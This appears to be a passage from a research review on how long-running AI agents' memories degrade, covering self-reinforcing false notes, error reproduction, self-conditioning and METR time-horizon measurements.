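| BEAM | up to 10 million | 10 days |
| LongMemEval-V2 | 25 million to 115 million | 26 days to 17 weeks |

The newest test contains as much material as weeks or months of work. But its histories consist of 100 to 500 separate short tasks, and answering a question requires information from 1.4 of them on average and five at most. In a project lasting weeks, a decision may depend on dozens of earlier decisions, several of which have since been revised.

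### How far a searchable log replaces loss with search

For exact details that the agent knows it needs, the replacement is nearly complete. The length of the history does not seem to be a serious obstacle either, since Codex scored only about one point lower when the history was more than four times as long. At three minutes per search, an agent could look up 20 things in an hour each day, but it could not check every step this way.

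However, all these tests give the agent the question. A working agent has to notice for itself that something is missing, and models are worse at this. When Chao and colleagues asked for help with a task without hinting that anything had changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the change into account in 71% of the easier cases and 55% of the harder ones, compared with 92% and 69% when asked about the change directly. This may also be why saving the full history to a file did not help the agents in Salle and colleagues' experiments. Training can make agents better at using a log, at least when they are given the questions. It raised GrepMem's score on service logs from 75.0% to 95.3%.

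A log also contains every outdated version of a fact. GrepMem lists matches from oldest to newest, ten at a time, so an agent that reads only the first page sees the oldest values. No log records a change the agent did not observe, such as a colleague's edit to a shared file, so the agent has to check the file itself.

The order that is awkward for finding current values helps with finding an original plan, because the plan is near the start of the log. An agent that knows it is following a plan also has a reason to look for it. An agent with a searchable log should therefore be less likely to lose a plan's goal and main steps than a prohibition or side finding that nothing in its current work brings to mind, although nobody has tested this over weeks of connected work.

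## False entries that reinforce themselves

A false entry is wrong from the start, unlike a stale entry, which was true when the agent wrote it. The agent's own work can make a false entry look more reliable over time. An agent that loses a detail may notice the gap and look it up, but a false entry hides the gap by giving the agent an answer.

### How a mistake gathers support

In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), an agent has to change a reservation under a rule that forbids paying for the change with a travel certificate. The agent tries to pay with one anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. The paper calls this a "self-confirmation trap", in which a stored lesson justifies an error that the agent has made.

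From there, the error can enter a loop:

1. The agent draws a wrong conclusion and stores it as an entry.
2. In a later task, the agent finds the entry or the harness inserts it.
3. The agent acts on the entry.
4. The agent reads the record of that action as support for the entry, and may store a new entry that agrees with it.

A false entry can reinforce itself even when the action it recommends fails. The agent can blame the order again if the reordered payment also fails, or credit the advice if some other payment goes through for an unrelated reason.

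An error can continue by three routes, which differ in what happens when someone deletes the original entry.

| Route | How the error continues | After deletion of the original entry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | The agent finds the same entry again and follows it | The error stops |
| Inheritance | A rewrite of the notes copies the claim into the new version | The error remains in the new version |
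| Reproduction | The agent acts on the entry and later draws a new lesson from the record of that action | The error remains in the new lesson |

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, introduced the term "error reproduction" for the third route. The model that writes the new lesson can repeat the old lesson's error even if it never receives that lesson, because the record contains actions that the old lesson caused. This feedback through action distinguishes the loop from the damage that consolidation does by itself.

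### When false entries spread

Suppose an agent follows each false entry in ten tasks before something corrects it. If one in twenty of those tasks leads the agent to store a new false entry, each false entry produces 0.5 others on average. Twenty false entries then lead to ten more, then five, and so on, for about 40 in total before the errors die out. If one task in five has this effect, each false entry produces two others on average, and a single one has over a thousand descendants in the tenth generation. False entries keep multiplying if this average stays above one. Correcting entries sooner or writing fewer new ones lowers it.

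Nobody has measured this threshold for an agent on a long project, but *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar one in a simpler setting. A model reads k entries picked at random from its store and answers a question, and its answer becomes a new entry. Entries are never deleted.

Suppose that a small share f of the entries is false. The chance that the model reads a false entry is then about k × f. If it copies the falsehood with probability γ, the share of new entries that are false is about k × f × γ. The store gets worse when this is larger than f, which happens when

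γ > 1/k.

The threshold copying rate is 1/k, where k is the number of entries per question, so with five entries it is 20%. Comparing the copying rate with this threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs on real facts.

Most runs ended near one of two extremes. Some stores that began with 90% false entries became mostly true, while others became almost entirely false. The first few steps largely determined the outcome, so two copies of an agent that start with the same errors can end up with very different notes.

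Models copied falsehoods less often when they knew more about the subject. When every entry in the store repeated the same falsehood, they copied it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least about and 41% of the time for those they knew best. A model cannot learn from its training which server holds a project's backups, so the 71% figure is probably the better guide for project notes.

The threshold applies only when the system picks entries at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked entries by embedding similarity, the share of runs in which falsehoods took over changed by 50 percentage points. Most real memory stores rank entries in some way, so the exact threshold does not apply to them.

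### Agents follow what they retrieve

The loop depends on agents acting on the entries they find. In an early study, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that they do so readily. They tested one agent that wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path, and one that identified attacks on a network. Each worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks and retrieved records of similar past tasks as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience-following". It helps when the stored output is correct, but it also carries stored errors into new outputs.

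The table shows each agent's success rate in percent under four rules for what to store.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond 100 to 180 initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks with correct results | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

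Two of the agents did worse when they stored every task than when they stored nothing new, even though they collected more than 2,000 examples. All three improved when they stored only correct results, which suggests that errors in the stored tasks caused the harm. The last row is a best case, because the researchers used known answers to pick out the correct results. Most experiments used GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also showed experience-following.

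Approval by a language model helped with hospital records but not with driving. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason such approval can fail. When an agent scores its own past answers, it gives many wrong ones a high score. An entry's influence depends on how often the agent finds it and how much the agent then trusts it. An inflated score raises that trust even if the search ignores scores. More capable judges were more accurate overall but still tended to overrate the same entries.

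Self-scored memory can still be better than none. On BIRD, a test of writing database queries, an agent answered 54.0% of the questions correctly with self-scored memory and 52.4% without memory. A method that lowered inflated scores raised its accuracy to 56.9%.

A single wrong lesson may also do little direct damage. Wang and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-Coder-Next attempt 30 AppWorld tasks with correct instructions, deliberately wrong ones, or none. It completed 40% of the tasks with correct instructions, 23% with none, and 20% with wrong ones, which is about one task fewer than with none. The greater risk is that the agent keeps using the wrong lesson, or writes more like it.

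### Where false lessons come from

An agent often has no information about why it failed, so it has to guess. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studies such guesses in Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a short reflection after each failed attempt and reads its reflections before the next attempt. The paper uses the term "memory confabulation" for a false account that the agent stores and keeps acting on despite evidence against it.

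The researchers examined logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. In 16 of the tasks, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections from those 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent had to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct task again before every attempt. A reflection can leave out the object and still be right about the failure, so some of the 121 may not have been false.

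To test whether the reflections caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt. With its reflections, those tasks had taken seven and eight attempts. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, which the researchers attribute to the model's limited ability.

The results for those 14 tasks are hard to interpret because the paper counts them as unsolved but also lists them as taking 2 to 14 attempts in the original logs, with the faulty reflections in memory. If the agent did solve them originally, its reflections may even have helped. So the experiment shows clear harm in only two tasks. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in every reflection but also solved only two of the 16, so avoiding this confusion was not enough to complete the harder tasks.

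Bad luck can also produce a false lesson. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 models, most of them recent, on 256 invented tasks. Each task offered two tools and a log of at least 180 past runs of each. One tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool and hit a temporary error, and a model then wrote a lesson from the run. A new session of the same model was given the log, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

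On average, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The lesson contained no information about the tools that was not already in the log and the last result. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

Some of these choices are defensible, since a recent error can be a sign that a tool has broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent of each other, and about 4 points when it included a statement that they were.

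Good luck had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The instructions for writing lessons may explain the difference. After a failed run, the model had to work out why the run had failed, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. The rate after bad luck fell from 11.6% to 3.1% when models received a single instruction for both outcomes that also let them write that nothing needed to change. Nakayashiki did not test whether this instruction would also keep a model from learning that a tool really had broken.

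Each model read one lesson once and never ran the tool it chose, so the experiment covers only part of one pass through the loop.

### Errors that survive a rewrite

An agent that rewrites its notes can carry over a false claim even while looking at evidence against it. Choi, Jeong and colleagues call this "self-consistency bias" in *KEEPER* (2026). Their agent used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. After every step, it rewrote its notes using the previous notes and the latest observation.

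In one episode, the notes placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The next rewrite of the notes corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot. Later rewrites repeated the claim, although the agent kept seeing an empty pot. Eventually the claim became vague and then disappeared, but the notes never included the fact that the pot was empty. The location error also came back after the correction.

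If a false claim disappears from the notes without a correction, nothing there prevents the agent from repeating the mistake. Checking only the final notes would not show whether the claim was corrected or just dropped. Choi and colleagues selected this episode afterwards as an example, so it does not show how common such errors are.

The invented phase numbers in Saha's code audit also survived by inheritance, and they gained apparent support from the agent's own work.

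### Errors that return in new lessons

An agent that stores no lessons cannot reuse a false one directly. Wang and colleagues built a memory system on this principle, which they call Anti-Persistence. It stores the record and outcome of every task. For a new task, it either shows the agent similar records or has a model write advice from them, and it discards the advice when the task ends.

The researchers compared four memory designs in three simulated settings: household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 tasks. After each round, they froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each agent completed after the tenth round, averaged over the three settings, and includes an agent without memory for comparison.

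| What the agent kept | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 |
| Task records | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 |
| Lessons | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 |
| Task records and lessons | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 |
| Task records, with temporary advice | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 |

Despite the paper's title, every memory design did better on average than no memory. Temporary advice gave the highest average with all three models, but it beat the next best design by about 8 points with the two weaker models and by less than 1 point with Gemma 4, the strongest.

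Agents that kept their lessons sometimes scored slightly higher than the agent that discarded them. In the science experiments with Gemma 4, the agent that kept both records and lessons completed 56.3% of the tasks, compared with 54.1% for the agent with temporary advice. In the household tasks with Gemma 4, Reflexion scored 98.0% and the agent with temporary advice scored 97.3%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

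The agents in the table differ in several ways, so Wang and colleagues also ran comparisons that varied only what happened to the advice after each task. Discarding the advice gave better results than storing it in all four comparisons, by 28 and 12 points with Llama 4 Scout and by 3 and 7 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

False lessons may not explain all of this gain. In a separate shopping test, GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before the agent stored it. This raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0% for the agent that kept only lessons. But adding the checked lessons to the agent with temporary advice lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. The check may have missed some errors, or a correct lesson may distract an agent that already has advice written for its current task.

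The direct evidence that errors lead to more errors is weaker. Wang and colleagues marked a lesson as suspect if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of the six combinations of model and setting, lessons written from the records of tasks in which the agent had seen a suspect lesson were more often suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points.

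This is only an association. If the agent retrieves certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, both the old and the new lessons will look suspect even if neither are false. The researchers did not show that the new lessons repeated the content of the old ones, or report how many lessons were in each group. They also acknowledge that discarding advice does not fully prevent old lessons from influencing new ones, because the stored records still contain the actions the advice led to.

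### What breaks the loop

An agent has less to guess when feedback shows why it failed. Among the tasks in Dixit and colleagues' logs that needed any reflections, the reflections mostly repeated themselves in 32% of household tasks, 82% of shopping tasks and 17% of programming problems. In the household and shopping tasks, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, while a failed test in a programming problem shows the agent what went wrong. The settings differ in other ways too, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

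The researchers then gave the household agent better feedback. A program went through the record of each failed attempt and listed the actions that had no effect. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than without memory. In the additional task, it had been following a search route from a different room layout. The list showed which action had failed, and the agent looked for another lamp.

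Feedback also has to arrive early, because a correction has more effect before the agent has added many false entries of its own. Chen and colleagues added a fixed number of verified entries to a store at different times, and found that the timing mattered more than the number. On a project lasting weeks, some beliefs are not tested early. An agent may misunderstand what the customer wants, write dozens of notes based on that misunderstanding, and discover the mistake only at a review in the third week.

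A check helps only if it does not share the agent's errors. Chen and colleagues tried a filter that admitted a new entry only if it agreed with what the store already contained. With every model, the store ended up about 99% false, because once most entries were false, the filter rejected true ones that contradicted them. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that, in their model of memory scores, a check can correct inflated scores only if it tracks the truth and its errors do not follow the agent's own. Running a program or looking up a fact meets this condition more easily than asking another language model.

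A link from an entry to its source can show how little evidence the entry has, for example when a note that a tool is unreliable is based on one temporary error. This helps only if the agent opens the link and gives the source more weight than the note. In Nakayashiki's experiment, some models still followed the lesson even though they could see the full log. Chen and colleagues found that marking where entries came from made no difference unless the marks were related to whether the entries were true. A label such as "confirmed by a test" should therefore help more than one that only names the author.

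### Beliefs that stop an agent from trying

An agent that wrongly believes a method works will use it, and the failures give it a chance to correct the mistake. If it wrongly believes a method does not work, it avoids the method and never sees it succeed. Dixit and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Du that identifies this kind of self-reinforcing error as the central risk of memories built from an agent's own reflections.

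Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *Is this machine playing?*. They placed 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. Each island had blocks, a rock and a ring, and the agents had no assigned goal. Every hour, the harness cleared each agent's context and reset its island, so only the agent's files carried over. Afterwards, the researchers gave each agent one-hour tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower.

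Agent 7 was among the weakest tower builders. Its notes contained the false belief that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief and ran the edited and unedited agents five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Only the notes differed, so the false belief had been making the agent's towers shorter. As long as the agent threw blocks, it could not learn from experience that placing them worked.

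Another agent disproved a similar belief. It had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed, but during the second hour it tried again from a greater height and succeeded. It then used the rock to reach the highest point on the island, which it had failed to reach an hour earlier. The agent had a reason to test the old note because its known methods could not achieve its goal, whereas an agent with a method that works tolerably well has no such reason.

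An agent can take a long time to discover that a note warning against a tool is wrong. Suppose it ignores the note in one task out of 50, and the tool works 85% of the time. The agent will need about 59 tasks on average to see its first success. By then it may have several notes that repeat the warning, and one success may not outweigh them. Bad luck could therefore have more lasting effects than good luck, since an unlucky failure can keep the agent away from a good tool, whereas after a lucky success it uses a poor tool again and soon sees it fail.

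A searchable log is of limited use here because it cannot contain attempts the agent never made. It does contain the failure that led to the belief, so the agent can check how strong the original evidence was. A second agent that starts without the notes can test the belief more independently. On the island, different agents recorded different false beliefs, and Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could correct each other by sharing what they find.

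The agents' notes were useful overall. When asked to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, agents with 30 hours of notes averaged 10.3 objects, compared with 3.5 for agents with empty notes. In the tower task, however, two of the agents with notes built towers only four blocks high, lower than any built by agents with empty notes.

The island runs lasted little more than a day, and the hourly reset gave the agents many chances to try something different. On a real project, mistakes have lasting consequences. An agent may therefore have good reason to avoid a method that its notes warn against, so a false belief could persist for weeks.

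A plan can stay coherent despite such a belief. An agent that avoids a good tool can still work towards its original goal, though more slowly. But if an agent wrongly believes that a required step is impossible or already finished, it can follow a consistent plan for weeks and still not reach the goal.

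## Whether errors multiply with the length of a task

An agent with accurate notes can still fail a long task, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. The classic argument assumes that the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. If p is 99%, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time.

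Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, trace these assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They also turn the formula round. The number of steps that an agent can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. So although the formula rules out long tasks for a slightly unreliable agent, it also predicts that small gains in accuracy will make much longer tasks possible.

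This formula rests on assumptions that are doubtful for real agents, as does the formula for whether a fact survives many rewrites. It underestimates the chance of success when agents catch errors before they do harm, but overestimates it when one error makes the next more likely.

### What repair changes

Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and catches 99% of these errors in time. Only one step in 10,000 then does lasting damage, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps is about 90%, compared with 0.004% if the agent caught no errors.

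The table extends the calculation to longer runs. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, as assumed here, the agent in the earlier example takes about 6,700 steps in a week and 27,000 in four weeks.

| Share of errors caught in time | 1,000 steps | One week | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 37% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 51% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 76% |

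Fixing errors slows their multiplication but doesn't stop it. The share of errors an agent catches can therefore be high enough for a task that takes a day but too low for one that takes a month, unless most of the errors it misses are harmless.

Agents repair many of their errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributes much of the recent progress on long tasks to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. How many errors an agent can repair depends on the work. A failed test exposes a bug within seconds, but an agent cannot take back an email it has sent.

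How often an agent catches its errors also depends on its stored state. An agent that has lost a rule, or wrongly believes that a step is finished, has no reason to check its work. Degraded memory may therefore do much of its harm by hiding errors that the agent would otherwise have corrected.

### A constant risk per minute of work

The steps in real work are hard to count, so METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against task length and uses the curve to find the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

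Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model could explain METR's data. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, which is known as a constant hazard rate. Its success rate then halves with every additional horizon of length. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

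S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon thus determines the horizon for every other success rate. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1.25), or about 0.32h, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours should complete 80% of tasks that take people 3.2 hours. The same calculation for 99% success gives about nine minutes.

In METR's 2025 study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the constant-hazard model predicts a gap of about three times. Later analyses used a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his earlier hypothesis of a constant hazard was probably wrong.

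*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a model that fits about as well as the constant-hazard model. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, which gives a success rate of h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is within the measured range. On this view, long tasks are harder, and agents could fail them more often even if errors don't accumulate.

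The table shows what each curve predicts for tasks shorter and longer than the 50% horizon.

| Curve | One tenth of the horizon | Four times the horizon | Ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 84% | 20% | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 31% | 20% |
| Difficulty rating | 91% | 20% | 9% |

The curves are fairly close for short tasks, where most of the data are, but far apart for long ones. A forecast for a project ten times as long as an agent's horizon therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

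### What repeated runs add

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that a falling hazard in METR's curves cannot establish that agents become more reliable as they work. The curves compare different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling hazard.

An agent with a 50% risk of failure per hour in half of its tasks and a 1% risk in the other half would complete about 75% of one-hour tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, a 75% success rate at one hour would imply only about 5% at ten hours. The agent would therefore seem to improve with time, although the risk within each task never changes. Ord had already noted this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

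Running the same task several times helps to separate the two explanations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. METR usually runs each task six times. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

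Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and the usual curve gave the right probabilities.

Failure therefore depends heavily on the task, and random slips explain less of it than p^n implies. Longer projects can still fail more often, because a project with more parts is more likely to contain one that the agent cannot do. A second attempt helps much less with this kind of failure than with a random slip.

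### Errors that cause further errors

The formula also assumes that one mistake does not affect the chance of another. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, it gets one of the words, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

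When they answered without writing out their reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Accuracy per turn also fell during the run, which a constant error rate cannot explain.

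Accuracy could have fallen because the history grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length was one cause. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call "self-conditioning".

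Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, made almost no errors at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they made more when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation, and a larger model may be better at picking up the pattern.

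Writing out their reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when all the earlier answers were wrong. The researchers suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a pattern. Their reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they handled each turn more independently.

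This result concerns new errors. An update counts as correct even if the previous total was wrong, so the result doesn't show that the models corrected earlier errors.

Other remedies worked less well. Gemma models told to recheck the total at every turn improved at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made mistakes in the check itself. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, because the model needed only the latest total from its history. Compaction could help in the same way.

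The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the p^n formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

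The task is much simpler than agent work. The researchers went through a published set of failed agent runs and judged that 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (shopping tasks) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because people can often disagree about whether a step was wrong and what caused it.

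### A wrong count that persists

An overall error rate can combine errors from abilities that fail in different ways. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured three such abilities separately over 400 steps. The small model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, received a series of records, each with a code and two numbers. At every step, it had to report how many records it had processed, add the two numbers, and say whether the code had appeared before. The last task required recognizing records from up to 300 steps earlier.

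In 20 runs, the model never lost count. Its error rate on the current record stayed below 0.5% per step and showed no clear increase over time. But its memory for earlier records got worse, with the risk of a first error in recognizing duplicates rising from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards.

Repeats from 5 or 40 steps back were no harder to recognize late in the run. The additional errors came partly from repeats much further back. For example, the model missed 20 of the 80 repeats from 150 steps earlier. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half of the run and once in the first.

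The count was less robust than it looked. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, and about 63% of its lines had the wrong number. The text had no clear effect on the model's handling of the current record. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognize duplicates but also made it lose count in every run.

Even repeating the rules before every step did harm, and every run had duplicate errors within 25 steps. Chen's pinned rules caused no comparable damage, but the harness inserted them only after a compaction, and the models were larger.

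Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number without correcting it. When every later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

This differs from self-conditioning because the wrong count did not have to cause new mistakes. The model could add one correctly at every step and still be wrong every time, like Saha's agent with its false phase numbers. An external record of the true state repairs this kind of error with little effort. In Serval's test, a program that had the right answer supplied that record. In real work, the record would have to come from a file, a database or a test result.

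### A horizon of about a working week

The time horizons METR measures have grown quickly despite these weaknesses. In METR's 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update and adds much longer tasks. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

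Models did worse on tasks without a clear measure of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent may catch far fewer of its errors on such tasks than in coding, because the feedback is so weak.

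METR stresses that a horizon of a working week describes the difficulty of a task in human working time, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can run for a week. If an agent is five times faster, a 40-hour task takes it eight hours, during which the agent in the illustration would compact its context twice. A full week of continuous work at this speed would equal 840 human working hours, or about five months of full-time work.

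METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many agents could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such tasks require memory, but they are also self-contained and come with clear instructions, unlike most projects that last for weeks.

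### How firm the horizon figures are

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

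Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its test set in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

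Nguyen and Fithian also question whether equal proportional increases in the horizon represent equal progress. In their analysis of METR's earlier test set, tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The longest tasks in that set took about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay the same beyond that, so the step from a week to a month could be unusually easy or unusually hard.

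### Much shorter horizons in real work

Records from AI companies' own research look less impressive. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

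The improvement since March is substantial but slower than METR's trend. If a typical task in this group takes three hours, the 50% horizon grew 1.9-fold assuming a constant hazard, or 2.9-fold using the difficulty-rating curve. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have given about 3.8-fold growth over the same seven months.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculates that extrapolating METR's results with a broader index of AI capabilities gives the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. This is 133 times his central estimate for real tasks at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

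These ratios overstate the disagreement with METR's measurements, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. When Naam matched the models on both sides more closely, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The tasks also differ, because METR's contain all the necessary information, whereas a task inside a company may depend on unwritten knowledge. Some company tasks may also be impossible, which would lower the success rate whatever their length. Naam discusses this objection.

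Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

OpenAI's data also fit the constant-hazard model poorly. If agents complete 46% of three-hour tasks, that model predicts an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, more than four times the 12 minutes implied by Naam's comparison. The agents fail at short tasks too often for errors accumulating at a steady rate to be the main explanation. Missing context, poor judgment or a lack of skill could each cause an agent to fail within minutes, long before its first compaction.

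### What these measures reveal about memory

A time horizon does not separate the causes of failure, because an agent scores zero whether it lacked a skill, misread the instructions or lost a test result in a summary. The rise in time horizons from under two hours to about a working week shows that degraded state has not stopped agents from completing many self-contained tasks of that length. But such a task may involve only a few compactions, and in software work the files preserve much of the progress.

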